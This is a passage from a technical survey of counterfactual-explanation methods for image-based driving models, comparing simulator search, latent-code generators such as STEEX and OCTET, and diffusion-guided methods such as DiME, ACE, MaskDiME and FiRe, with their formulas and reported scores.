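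Two simple checks can catch many such errors. One is to edit a patch of empty road of the same size and see how much the output changes. The other is to repeat the removal with a different editor and keep only the flips that both editors produce. Panda and colleagues have a second set of editing tools, built from open-source models, that would allow the second check.

Some planners can be tested without image editing. SparseDrive first detects the road users in six camera images and then plans a path around them. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) deletes a detected road user between these two stages, which leaves no gap in the image to fill. The image processing runs only once per frame, and an audit of 81 frames takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. But the test covers only what the planner has detected as a road user, so it cannot reveal that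 the planner relies on a billboard. The stored image features may also still contain traces of the deleted object.

### Searching over simulator settings

A simulator can render the same scene again without an object, so the gap doesn't have to be filled in. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) uses the open-source driving simulator CARLA to remove each object in turn and measure how the driving changes. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) replays scripted CARLA scenes, changing only the car's action or removing only the event it had to react to.

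A simulator can also change settings that are hard to edit in a photograph. Suppose a search may vary these five:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Traffic light | red, amber, green |
| Distance to the car ahead | 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres |
| Weather | clear, cloudy, light rain, heavy rain, fog |
| Pedestrian | none, on the left, on the right |
| Time of day | noon, dusk, night |

There are 3 × 6 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 810 combinations. From any starting scene, 15 changes affect one setting and 86 affect two, so 101 queries cover every change of up to two settings.

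Random sampling is practical again here. If 5% of the combinations flip the decision, random sampling finds a flip after 20 queries on average and has a 95% chance of finding one within 59. The √*d* problem almost disappears, because √*d* is 2.2 for five settings, compared with 627 for the colour values of a road image. Each random draw produces a complete street scene instead of noise, so a person can understand any flip it finds.

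However, someone has to choose the settings in advance. If the model reacts to billboards but no setting controls them, the search cannot reveal this.

Guided search is worth using when flips are rare or each test is slow. If every test is a one-minute drive in real time, all 810 combinations take 13.5 hours. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) reports that evolutionary search is popular for such tests because it can handle many settings with few completed runs. Most of the work it covers still draws the first scenes at random. Another option when runs are slow is Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the completed runs and uses it to choose the next scene.

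These tests usually search for any dangerous scene, such as one where the car hits a pedestrian even though the collision-warning system has them in view. A search for counterfactual examples would also have to penalise distance from the original settings.

*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) compares random and guided scene generation with equal computing time. The guided method, which is simpler than evolutionary or Bayesian search, divides possible situations into 216 types, generates 20,000 candidate maps and simulates only those that contain a type not yet covered. It covered about 80% of the types, while the random generator covered 36% after simulating an average of 218 maps.

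The comparison is fair on running time, and it shows how much time a quick check before each simulation can save. But the guided method selects maps for coverage, so it was likely to score higher on that measure. Higher coverage does not by itself mean that a search finds more faults or more flips.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used CARLA to make sets of images that differ in only one respect. The sets vary whether a pedestrian or traffic barrel is present, how many there are, which side of the road a pedestrian is on, which of a truck's indicators is flashing, and which way a pedestrian or bicycle is facing. For nearly all of these, the object appears at six distances from 5 to 50 metres, with 500 images for each option at each distance.

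They used the images to test whether a simple linear classifier could read each property from the internal activations of small vision-language models, not to flip driving decisions. The classifier could usually tell whether an object was present, but direction was much harder, and performance fell quickly with distance. In some cases the activations contained the information, but the model still answered the question wrongly.

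These results matter for object removal because if a driving model barely detects a pedestrian 50 metres away, removing the pedestrian will not change its decision. The search would then classify the pedestrian as irrelevant, when the model has failed to detect someone it should respond to. Repeating the removal at several distances can reveal this failure, because removal should start to change the decision as the pedestrian gets closer.

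A change that flips a model's decision in a simulator may not flip it on camera images. Rendered streets differ from photographs in texture, lighting and sensor noise, and a model trained on photographs may react to those differences. If it switches to "stop" in simulated fog, the cause could be fog in general or the way this simulator draws it. To find out, a user can run the model on real photographs of similar scenes with and without fog.

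The simulator also cannot start from an ordinary query image. A BDD100K photograph has no settings file to edit, so someone would first have to rebuild the street in the simulator and check that the model makes the same decision there.

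## Searching inside an image generator

Unlike a simulator, an image generator can start from an ordinary photograph, if we first find a code that makes it redraw the photograph. The search then changes this code instead of the pixels, and the decision model receives the image generated from the changed code.

### From pixels to codes

Let *G* be a generator that turns a code *z* into an image *G(z)*, and let *z^q* be the code that reproduces the query image. Jacob and colleagues rewrite the search objective as

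$$\min_{z}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(z)),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\,L_{\text{dist}}(z^{q},\,z)$$

The distance now compares two codes instead of two images. To lower the total, the search works backwards through the decision model to find how each pixel affects the loss, then through the generator to find how each code value affects it. For each code value, it multiplies every pixel's effect on the loss by how much the code value changes that pixel, then adds up the results.

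When a code value turns a lamp green, the search therefore measures the combined effect of all the lamp's pixels. An adversarial perturbation has to change thousands of pixels in a particular pattern, so the search can find one only if some combination of code values produces that pattern.

The generator produces plausible candidates only when the codes resemble those used in its training. When Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0, so that nothing kept the code near its starting point, the images became less like natural images.

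### Two methods that failed on road scenes

Singla's and Rodríguez's teams developed the two main early methods largely on face portraits. In *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a discriminator network learns to tell generated images from real ones, and a generator network learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

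The generator receives a code for the query image and a requested probability range for the decision model's output. Training penalises the generator if the decision model's output for the new image falls outside that range, or if the opposite request does not restore the original image. A user can then raise the requested probability in small steps and see how the image changes. This method needs no separate search for each image, but each decision model needs its own trained generator.

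Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, search separately for each image. Their method, DiVE, uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of an encoder and a decoder trained together to compress images into short codes and restore them. They chose a version that encourages each value in the code to control one attribute, such as hair colour. DiVE uses gradient descent to search for several small changes to the code at once, and penalises changes that point in similar directions.

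DiVE can also avoid trivial explanations, such as removing a smile to flip a smile classifier. It estimates which code values influence the classifier most and holds them fixed, so the search has to flip the decision by changing other values. On a road scene, the equivalent would be to keep the traffic light fixed and see what else changes the decision from "stop" to "move forward".

Jacob and colleagues retrained both methods on BDD100K. DiVE's reconstructions were nearly uniformly grey, so there was nothing to search. Progressive Exaggeration produced blurred images that had lost important details. The FID scores show how much harder the road images were, with the smile classifier as the decision model for the faces:

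| Method | Faces, 128 by 128 | Faces, 256 by 256 | Road images, 512 by 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive Exaggeration | 35.8 | 52.4 | 141.6 |
| DiVE | 29.4 | 107.0 | no usable images |
| STEEX | 10.2 | 21.9 | 58.8 |

In a cropped portrait, the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place, whereas a road scene can have a car or a traffic light almost anywhere. If a short code cannot record where the objects are, the decoder's safest output is a blend of many possible streets, which probably explains the grey images. DiVE already had trouble with the larger face images, where a face-recognition network matched its reconstructions to the right person in only 45.9% of cases. Progressive Exaggeration changes the style of the whole image, which suits a single face better than a street with many small, independent objects.

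### STEEX: one code for each class of object

STEEX avoids the layout problem by giving the generator a map of the scene. The code only has to describe what each kind of object looks like. The search works as follows:

1. A segmentation network assigns each pixel of the query image to one of 20 classes, such as road, car or tree. This gives the map *S^q*.
2. An encoder computes one code *z_c* for each class *c* from the image and the map.
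3. The generator draws an image from the map and the codes.
4. The decision model runs on this image, and the search computes the loss and its gradient.
5. The Adam optimiser moves the codes a small step. Steps 3 to 5 run 100 times, with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.3.
6. The generator draws the final image from the last set of codes.

The objective is

$$\min_{z}\; L_{\text{decision}}(M(G(S^{q},z)),\,y)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{c=1}^{20}\lVert z^{q}_{c}-z_{c}\rVert_2^2$$

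The map *S^q* and all network weights stay fixed. The generator comes from *SEAN* (2019), which spreads each class's code over the pixels of that class and uses the result to adjust the generator's activations there. A new code for traffic lights can therefore turn a red light green and leave the road almost unchanged.

Jacob and colleagues chose the highest λ that still flipped more than 99.5% of decisions on the training images. They used the same λ for every image and always ran all 100 steps. The procedure does not return to an earlier image that had already flipped the decision and was closer to the original, so an example may differ from the original more than necessary.

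A user can restrict the search to chosen classes, so that step 5 updates only their codes. When several changes appear together, this can help show which ones were needed. In the example at the start of the report, STEEX turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. A second search, restricted to traffic lights, also flipped the decision, so the change to the brake lights was unnecessary.

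Restricted searches still alter the rest of the image slightly, because the generator never reproduces the photograph exactly. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) later required the image to stay identical to the original outside the chosen region.

Jacob and colleagues tested STEEX on five classifiers, one for road images and four for faces, and it flipped more than 99.5% of decisions on each. On road images its FID was 58.8, but the reconstructions already had an FID of 56.3 before any search, so the search added only 2.5. The score therefore mostly measures how well the generator reconstructs road images. The score also compares the results with the query images, so a method that returned exact copies would score a perfect 0.

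The distance term matters more than the quality of the map, at least on faces. Removing the term cut the share of smile examples that still showed the same person from 97.6% to 65.2%. Replacing the predicted maps with hand-made ones raised that share only to 98.9%. Faces have few small parts, so map errors may matter more in road scenes, where a missed traffic light gets no code of its own.

STEEX has two main limitations on road scenes. The layout is fixed, so STEEX cannot move, add or remove objects, and therefore cannot show that the distance to the car ahead mattered. All cars in a scene also share one code, so the search cannot control one car's brake lights independently of the others. Jacob and colleagues show a scene in which the brake lights of the car ahead changed more than those of a car beside it, and they suggest that the decision model relies mainly on the car ahead. The difference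 could also come from how the generator applies the shared code to cars of different sizes.

### OCTET: movable blobs

OCTET, from Zemni and colleagues, lifts both restrictions by describing the scene as a collection of 40 "blobs", each with its own position and appearance. Its generator is a version of *BlobGAN*, which Epstein, Park and colleagues (2022) built for indoor scenes. Each blob is an ellipse defined by two coordinates for its centre, a size, an aspect ratio and an angle. It also has two lists of feature values that determine what the generator draws there.

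Epstein and colleagues trained the generator without labels for objects. All points inside a blob share the same features, which encourages the generator to use one blob for one object. At each point of the image, a blob's opacity is

$$o=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-d)}}$$

where *s* is the size value and *d* grows from 0 with the distance from the blob's centre. With *s* = 2, the opacity at the centre is 0.88. With *s* = −8 it is 0.0003, and the object is gone. Removing a car thus becomes a gradual change in one number, which gradient descent can make. Raising *s* again brings the blob back, so the search can also add objects.

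Zemni and colleagues trained this generator on BDD100K and reduced each list of features to 256 values. The search therefore has

$$40\times(5+256+256)=20{,}680$$

variables, about a nineteenth of the 393,216 colour values. Only 200 of them control where the objects are and what shape they have.

The generator protects against adversarial perturbations because of what it has learned to draw, not because it has a smaller number of directions. Its directions are far from random, and most of them move or recolour something visible. By the √(*d*/*m*) rule, 20,680 random directions would still contain a flip at about 4.4*r*. With *r* = 0.5, that flip would change each colour value by less than one brightness level.

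OCTET proceeds in four steps:

1. An encoder predicts the 40 blobs from the query image.
2. Gradient descent adjusts the blobs until the generator's image matches the query image as closely as possible. This is the inversion, and it gives the starting code *z^q*.
3. A second round of gradient descent changes the blobs to reach the target decision.
4. The generator draws the counterfactual example from the changed blobs.

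With *φ_k* for the spatial values of blob *k* and *ψ_k* for its features, the distance in the third step is

$$L_{\text{dist}}(z,z^{q})=\sum_{k=1}^{40}\lVert\varphi_k-\varphi_k^{q}\rVert_1+\lVert\psi_k-\psi_k^{q}\rVert_1$$

This is the same sum of absolute differences that produces scattered dots when a search applies it to pixels. In OCTET, each value belongs to a blob, so changing a few values usually changes only a few objects. The formula does not guarantee this, because ten equal changes add the same amount to the distance whether they all affect one car or are spread over ten cars.

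A user can let the search change only positions, only appearance, or only certain blobs. To choose a blob, the user has to know what it draws. Zemni and colleagues switched off each blob in 200 generated scenes and used a segmentation network to count the pixels that each class lost. Six blobs drew mostly cars. They also plotted where each blob's centre lay in 10,000 generated images, which suggested, for example, that blob 30 draws a car in the middle of the picture and blob 35 draws one on the right.

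### STEEX and OCTET compared

Zemni and colleagues ran both methods on four driving actions with several values of λ. At its best setting, each method flipped at least 99% of the decisions for every action. A stronger distance term lowered the flip rate, to 44.1% for right turns in one STEEX setting. Flip rate alone therefore hardly distinguishes the two methods once λ is tuned.

OCTET's images were more realistic than STEEX's, as measured by FID. A version of OCTET that could change only appearance, which makes the comparison fairer, also stayed closer to the query image, as measured by LPIPS. The full version's LPIPS scores varied widely because LPIPS heavily penalises moving an object, even when a person would consider the change small.

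Samadi, Shirian and colleagues (2023), in *SAFE*, quote a single set of results for each method. The table puts these next to the scores that Zemni and colleagues measured for reconstructions alone:

| Score | STEEX | OCTET |
|---|---|---|
| FID of reconstructions | 60.2 | 53.3 |
| FID of counterfactual examples | 61.35 | 54.95 |
| LPIPS of reconstructions | 0.435 | 0.423 |
| LPIPS of counterfactual examples | 0.451 | 0.422 |
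| Flip rate | 97.3% | 96.1% |

OCTET's entire lead over STEEX in FID is already present in the reconstructions, even though STEEX had hand-annotated maps for that test. OCTET's search adds no measurable LPIPS distance, so nearly all the difference between its counterfactual examples and the photographs comes from reconstructing the scene.

Zemni and colleagues draw the same conclusion and name inversion as the main source of unnecessary changes. When they started from generated images, which need no inversion, the search changed few things. For a real photograph, it is therefore better to compare the counterfactual example with the reconstruction, since differences from the photograph may come from inversion and have nothing to do with the decision.

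### When the reconstruction flips the decision

The reconstruction is a useful baseline only if the decision model responds to it as it does to the photograph. Suppose the model outputs "stop" for a street with a faint brake light ahead, and the reconstruction loses the light. The model may then output "move forward" before the search has changed anything. If "move forward" is the target decision, the search starts with the target already reached and a distance of zero, so it will change the image little, if at all. The reconstruction error caused this flip, so the search result doesn't explain the model's original decision.

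OCTET's inversion therefore minimises four terms:

$$\text{LPIPS}(G(z),x^{q})+L_2(G(z),x^{q})+L_2(f_M(x^{q}),f_M(G(z)))+L_2(z,E(x^{q}))$$

The first two compare the images. The third compares *f_M*, the features that the decision model computes in its last convolutional layer. The fourth keeps the code near the encoder's first guess, *E(x^q)*. Zemni and colleagues removed each term in turn and measured how many reconstructions kept the original decision:

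| Inversion | FID | LPIPS | Decision kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 53.3 | 0.423 | 91.3% |
| Without LPIPS | 50.2 | 0.562 | 92.8% |
| Without the pixel difference | 57.0 | 0.427 | 91.4% |
| Without the decision model's features | 54.4 | 0.415 | 73.0% |
| Without the link to the encoder's guess | 52.0 | 0.418 | 91.3% |

Reconstructions made without the decision model's features were slightly closer to the photographs by LPIPS, but 27% of them changed the decision. Evidently, a reconstruction can look right and still lose what the decision depended on. The encoder's unadjusted initial estimate kept only 71.5% of decisions.

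Even with all four terms, 8.7% of reconstructions changed the model's decision. Each action has only two possible answers, so a reconstruction that changes the answer under study produces the target decision and can count as a success. Some of OCTET's flip rate may therefore come from the reconstruction. A user can check for this with one model query on the reconstruction and discard the image if the decision changed.

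The scores can also fail to reflect a lost object. Without the fourth term, some grey cars that blended into the road disappeared from the reconstructions, but LPIPS and the share of decisions that stayed the same did not get worse. If such a car is one of two reasons to stop, each sufficient on its own, the model still decides to stop when the car is missing, so the search cannot show that the car mattered.

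The feature term also has a weakness, because it rewards any image that produces the right activations. The inversion could in principle preserve a decision through a faint pattern instead of restoring the brake light, so someone still has to look at the reconstruction.

STEEX relies on its encoder alone and has no term for the decision model. Jacob and colleagues scored its road reconstructions only by FID, which does not measure how many decisions changed. Zemni and colleagues found that STEEX's reconstructions sometimes lost lane markings and brake lights that OCTET's kept, but sometimes showed background details, such as the shapes of trees, more accurately.

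### SAFE: changes confined by a saliency map

SAFE edits the photograph directly, so it doesn't need inversion. Samadi and colleagues first use Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method, to compute a saliency map of the regions that most influenced the decision. A generator then takes the image, the map and the target decision, and outputs new colours and a mask that determines where to apply them.

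During training, an extra penalty discourages changes outside the salient regions:

$$L_{\text{fuse}}=\lVert (x-x')\odot(1-s)\rVert_1$$

Here *x′* is the changed image and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A change is not penalised where the saliency is 1 and is fully penalised where it is 0. As with Progressive Exaggeration, all the optimisation happens in training, and each new image needs only one run of the generator.

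In one scene, SAFE faded out the vehicle ahead to change "stop" to "go". SAFE flipped 93.8% of decisions, whereas AttentionGAN, the GAN it builds on, flipped 55.1% without the saliency map. SAFE's changes also covered less of the image. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 5 had little further effect on coverage and slightly increased the average pixel change, from 0.021 to 0.026, although the penalty should reduce it.

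Samadi and colleagues report an FID of 28.45 and an LPIPS of 0.204 for SAFE, about half the scores they quote for STEEX and OCTET. The scores are not directly comparable, because SAFE worked on images of 256 by 128 pixels, a quarter of the size, and explained a different network, a ResNet50. SAFE can also leave much of the photograph untouched, which improves both scores, while STEEX and OCTET redraw every pixel. The figures show the advantage of avoiding inversion, but they do not establish that SAFE finds better explanations.

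By default, STEEX and OCTET can change every class or blob, but the user can also restrict the search to selected features. Samadi and colleagues criticise both methods for this restriction, which may exclude a closer counterfactual elsewhere. SAFE has a similar restriction because its saliency map shows what influences the current decision. An empty patch of road may have little influence on "move forward", yet a pedestrian placed there could change the decision to "stop". SAFE's penalty discourages such a change but does not rule it out.

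They also write that the saliency map leads to a global minimum, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. The generator learns to do well on average over the training images, and it runs only once on a new photograph, with no check for whether a smaller change would have been enough.

### VOCCE: searching over object slots

VOCCE, a newer method from *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (ICML 2026), returns to separate codes for separate objects. It represents an image as a set of "slots", each a code for one object or part, and a diffusion model draws the image from these slots. The search uses the classifier's gradient both to steer the denoising steps and to change the slots.

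VOCCE also addresses the drift that Jacob and colleagues saw at λ = 0. It fits a Gaussian mixture (a statistical model made of several overlapping clusters) to the slots and penalises the search for moving a slot far from all the clusters. OCTET has no comparable model of which blobs are realistic and relies on staying near the starting code.

The experiments used ClevrTex, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple textured objects, and two collections of face portraits, but no road scenes. VOCCE's edits were more local and its images more realistic than those of earlier methods, and participants in a user study preferred its edits. ClevrTex scenes contain several objects, but these are much easier to separate than overlapping parked cars at night. It remains unknown whether a slot would reliably capture a distant traffic light.

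### What the generator cannot draw

A search inside a generator can find only images that the generator can produce. If a decision model reacts to the writing on a billboard but the generator blurs all writing, no code will reveal the reaction. A failed search could therefore mean either that the decision does not depend on the billboard or that the generator cannot change the billboard in the way that matters. Removing the billboard with an image editor would be a better test.

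An image generator can produce some scenes that are rare in its training images. Epstein and colleagues removed the bed from generated bedrooms by switching off its blob, although almost every bedroom in the training data had a bed. They also produced a room with two ceiling fans. Such combinations are possible because the generator has a separate code for each object, but each object still has to resemble something the generator has learned.

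Shared training data can also hide which features a decision model uses. STEEX and OCTET train their generators on BDD100K, and the decision model is trained on BDD-OIA, whose clips come from BDD100K. If green lights nearly always appear with moving traffic in these recordings, the generator may rarely produce one without the other, and the search cannot separate their effects on the decision.

*Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) argues that a counterfactual example should match what the model has learned about the data, even if this differs from the data itself and makes the image unrealistic. Its test compares the counterfactual example with sampled inputs that the model strongly associates with the target decision. For a badly trained model, those samples may look nothing like real inputs.

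A driving model might switch to "move forward" for a green traffic light and also for a meaningless green smear. A generator would tend to show the traffic light, which makes the model look more sensible than it is. The example would still be correct, since the deployed model does change its decision on that image, and this is an advantage over explaining a robustly trained substitute. But the example shows only one of the features that can change the model's decision, and the generator influences which one.

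Better generators reduce the problem of missing content. *SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) searches with large pretrained image generators without retraining them for the task, so the range of possible changes no longer depends on one driving dataset. Driving world models, which generate video of how a scene continues, can also draw moving traffic. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* describes one from Waymo that replays a recorded drive along a different route. However, such a model usually changes the car's action and predicts the scene that follows, whereas a search for counterfactual examples changes the scene until the driving model chooses a different action.

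## Search guided by diffusion models

STEEX and OCTET first have to find a code for the photograph, and details can get lost in that step. A diffusion model can start from the photograph itself. The search adds noise to the photograph until the fine details disappear, then steers the model towards the target decision as it fills the details back in.

### How a diffusion model adds and removes noise

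A diffusion model works with a fixed series of noise levels, often several hundred. The image is clean at level 0 and practically pure noise at the last level. The noisy version of an image *x* at level *t* is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\;x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

Here *ε* holds an independent random number for every colour value, with mean 0 and variance 1, and *α_t* falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as *t* rises. Suppose colour values run from −1 to 1 and a lit brake lamp has a red value of 0.8. When *α_t* is 0.9, the lamp's noisy value is 0.76 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, so the lamp still stands out. When *α_t* is 0.1, the value is 0.25 plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.95, so a lamp of a few pixels disappears in the noise, although the average colours of large areas such as road and sky still differ.

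During training, a network receives images with known noise added and learns to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels. At each level, the network gives the average *μ(z_t)* and variance *Σ(z_t)* of a distribution over slightly cleaner images, and the program draws the next image, *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, at random from it.

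A search for counterfactual examples adds noise to the query image only up to an intermediate level *τ*, because starting from pure noise would produce an image of an unrelated street. A low *τ* preserves nearly everything in the query image, while a high *τ* allows the diffusion model to redraw whole objects, including ones that have nothing to do with the decision.

To steer the result, the search computes a loss *L* that is low when the decision is close to the target, and shifts every denoising step against its gradient:

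$$z_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(z_t)-\Sigma(z_t)\,\nabla_{z_t}L,\;\Sigma(z_t)\big)$$

### The decision model needs clean images

This formula requires the loss for a noisy image, but the decision model learned from clean photographs. Its output on a partly noisy image of a street may be meaningless, and the gradient of that output may point in a useless direction.

The original guidance method used a classifier trained on noisy images. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022) point out in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that this seriously limits the method for counterfactual examples, because the classifier to be explained has usually not been trained on noisy images. Training a second classifier on them would raise the same objection as adversarial training, because the result would explain the new classifier and not the deployed one.

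The search therefore needs a clean image as input to the decision model at every step, but the image it is editing is still noisy. The methods below differ mainly in how they obtain that clean image.

### DiME: full denoising at every step

DiME, the method in that 2022 paper, denoises a copy of the image completely before each gradient computation:

1. Add noise to the query image up to level *τ*.
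2. Run the decision model on the current clean image and compute the gradient of the loss. In the first round, the clean image is the query image itself.
3. Use this gradient to steer one denoising step, from *z_t* to *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub>.
4. Denoise a copy of *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub> all the way without guidance. This gives the clean image for the next round.
5. Return to step 2 until no noise is left.
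6. If the decision has not flipped, give the decision loss more weight and start again.

The loss combines the decision loss with a perceptual loss, which compares network activations for the candidate and the query image. A small pixel-difference term also keeps the result close to the original.

Step 3 takes one generator pass and step 4 takes *t* − 1, so a full run takes

$$\tau+(\tau-1)+\dots+1=\frac{\tau(\tau+1)}{2}$$

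passes. With DiME's default of *τ* = 60, that is 1,830. Doubling *τ* to 120 would raise it to 7,260, about four times as many.

Computing the exact gradient would also require backpropagating through every denoising step used to make the copy, which takes too much memory. Jeanneret and colleagues instead solve the noise formula for the clean image and treat the noise as fixed, so the gradient for the noisy image is the gradient for the clean image divided by √*α_t*. This is an approximation, because the denoised copy depends on *z_t* in a more complicated way.

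Step 4 is also random, so a different draw would give a somewhat different clean image and gradient. Averaging several draws would be more accurate but would multiply the computation. DiME uses one draw per step and relies on the errors partly cancelling out over the 60 steps.

The 2022 experiments used only face portraits of 128 by 128 pixels. DiME's FID for changing smiles was 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE. DiME's default settings worked poorly on larger images. When Jeanneret and colleagues ran it on 256-by-256 faces for their 2023 paper on ACE, it flipped only 41% of decisions at first and 97% after they strengthened the guidance. On road images they reduced *τ* from 60 to 45 of 200 steps, which improved the images, but they could not raise the flip rate above 90.5%.

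### ACE: a gradient attack through a denoising filter

ACE (Adversarial Counterfactual Explanations) edits a clean image instead of a noisy one, and uses the diffusion model as a filter in front of the decision model. The search minimises

$$L_{\text{decision}}\big(M(F(x)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,d(x,x^{q})$$

where the filter *F* adds a little noise to the candidate *x* and removes it again. On road images, the procedure is:

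1. Add noise to the candidate up to step 5 of 100, then denoise it in five steps.
2. Run the decision model on the filtered image and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient for the unfiltered candidate, working backwards through the decision model and all five denoising steps.
4. Change the candidate slightly against the gradient, and repeat from step 1 until 50 updates are complete.
5. Mark the pixels that changed most, and widen the marked area with a square of 15 by 15 pixels.
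6. Add noise to the result and denoise it once more. Before each denoising step, replace everything outside the marked area with the query image at the same noise level.

Apart from the filter, steps 1 to 4 are an ordinary adversarial attack. Adding noise and then denoising usually removes a faint pattern that would otherwise flip the decision, so such a pattern hardly lowers the loss, but a visible change such as a lamp turning from red to green remains. The decision model keeps its original weights, which avoids the main problem with robust training.

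Computing the exact gradient is practical here because the filter has only five steps. Steps 5 and 6 then restore the parts of the photograph that the filter changed unnecessarily. For example, the filter may change the hair in a portrait while the search is changing the smile.

Jeanneret and colleagues found that using the ℓ₁ distance gave small, local edits, while using the straight-line distance (ℓ₂) gave broader ones.

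For road scenes, they trained the diffusion model on 10,000 images from BDD100K and only on the lightest quarter of the noise levels. The model cannot generate a street from pure noise, but ACE does not need it to. If they used the same model for DiME, this may explain why fewer steps worked better there. A quarter of DiME's 200 steps is 50, so starting at the default of 60 would have required noise levels the model was not trained on, while 45 is just within the trained range.

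The light noise also limits what ACE can change. The outlines of cars and buildings survive five noising steps out of 100, so the search mostly recolours small areas. In the published road examples, it often painted traffic-light colours onto buildings.

### FastDiME and MaskDiME: estimating the clean image in one step

FastDiME keeps DiME's guided path but drops the complete denoising of a copy. According to Guo and colleagues, whose MaskDiME builds on the same idea, it estimates the clean image directly from the network's noise prediction *ε̂*:

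$$\hat x=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\varepsilon(z_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

This is the noise formula solved for *x*. The number of generator passes now grows linearly with the number of steps instead of quadratically.

The estimate is less reliable at high noise levels. When *α_t* is 0.5, an error of 0.1 in the predicted noise causes an error of 0.1 in the image, but when *α_t* is 0.1 it causes an error of 0.3. The estimate also tends towards the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. If a traffic lamp could equally be red or green, the average is a dull yellow. The decision model then receives something like an amber light, whereas full denoising would produce a red or a green one.

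In an experiment with smiling faces, Guo and colleagues replaced DiME's full denoising with the one-step estimate and added no other improvement. The flip rate fell from 97.2% to 55.2%, and FID rose from 3.17 to 95.76. Making the guidance eight times as strong raised the flip rate to 100%, but FID was still 15.94 and the images had visible artefacts.

FastDiME limits such damage with a mask based on how far each pixel has moved from the original. MaskDiME bases its masks on the decision model's gradients instead, and recomputes them at every step:

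1. Compute how strongly each pixel of the current clean estimate affects the decision loss.
2. Select the 10% of pixels with the largest effect (5% for smiles) and widen the selection slightly. Only these pixels of the noisy image take the guided step.
3. Reset all other pixels to the query image with the right amount of noise added.
4. Make a new clean estimate, and keep it only where the effect was in the top 5%. Use the query image everywhere else.

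Step 4 uses a smaller mask because the decision loss would otherwise lose its influence too early. Its gradient shrinks as the clean estimate approaches the target decision, and the terms that keep the image close to the original then dominate.

In the smile experiment, a fixed mask lowered FID from 15.94 to 4.21. Masks that followed the gradient lowered it to 0.71 with a flip rate of 100%, so much of MaskDiME's quality comes from the masks.

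The masks may also restrict what the search can find in a street. Ten per cent of a 512-by-256 image is about 13,100 pixels, or a square of 114 by 114. This is enough for traffic lights and brake lights, but a lorry directly ahead can be larger. Like SAFE's saliency map, the masks can miss an empty patch of road where adding a pedestrian would change the decision, but unlike the map, they can move during the search.

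### FiRe: one noise level and an early stop

All the guided paths above run from high noise to low noise. Early steps can make large changes but are hard to confine, while late steps are precise but can make only small changes. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this trade-off by keeping the noise level fixed and editing the same noisy image repeatedly.

FiRe obtains its clean images from a Pixel Mean Flow model, a network trained to turn a noisy image into a clean one in a single pass. The search works as follows:

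1. Mix the query image with noise, in proportions of 0.6 to 0.4.
2. Find the pixels that most affect the target decision. Keep the largest connected group and widen it.
3. Change the noisy image against the gradient of the loss, inside this region and all regions from earlier rounds.
4. Predict the clean image and blend it into the query image, but only inside the current region.
5. Run the decision model. Stop if the target decision has a probability of at least 0.85, and otherwise return to step 2, for at most 15 rounds.

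The size of each change depends on how much is still missing. In round *k*, counted from 0, it is

$$\eta_k=\eta\cdot\frac{k}{14}\cdot\frac{0.85-p}{0.85}$$

where *p* is the current probability of the target decision and *η* is 0.02. The first round uses a fixed 0.006. In round 7, an image with *p* = 0.5 gets a strength of 0.0041, and one with *p* = 0.8 gets only 0.0006.

On 256-by-256 portraits, editing at a fixed noise level flipped 95.2% of smile decisions, while following a path of decreasing noise with the same network flipped 90.3%. Adding the masks raised the flip rate to 99.9% and lowered FID from 19.13 to 3.97. Adaptive strength and early stopping then lowered FID to 1.98. More than 99% of the successful searches stopped within ten rounds.

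FiRe's results also depend on the noise level. When the level was lowered from 0.4 to 0.2, FiRe flipped only 87.3% of decisions. At 0.8 it still flipped 99.9%, but FID rose to 12.6.

Zeng and colleagues tested FiRe only on faces and on chest X-rays, where the task was to remove a pacemaker that the classifier relied on. These tasks suit a search that edits one connected region. A street with both a red light and a stopped car ahead would be harder, because either one is enough for the decision "stop". FiRe can change both in the noisy image over several rounds, but in step 4 the decision model receives an image with only the current region's changes. Unless the regions merge, the other cause is restored from the query image and the decision stays at "stop". A version for road scenes would probably have to keep the changes in several regions at once.

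### TIME: a black-box route

DiME, ACE, MaskDiME and FiRe need the decision model's gradients, but TIME, described in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023), needs only the model's decisions. It trains new "words" for those decisions into Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text prompts.

Such a word, or token, is a list of numbers that takes the place of an ordinary word in the prompt. The method has a preparation stage, which covers steps 1 and 2, and a search for each image:

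1. Learn a context token from all training images, so that a prompt containing it helps Stable Diffusion denoise them. This token captures what the images have in common, for instance that they show streets through a windscreen.
2. Run the decision model on every training image and sort the images by decision. Learn one token from each group.
3. Invert the query image by running the denoising process backwards to level *τ*, with the token for the original decision in the prompt.
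4. Denoise the result with the token for the target decision.
5. Run the decision model on the new image. If the decision has not flipped, try other settings.

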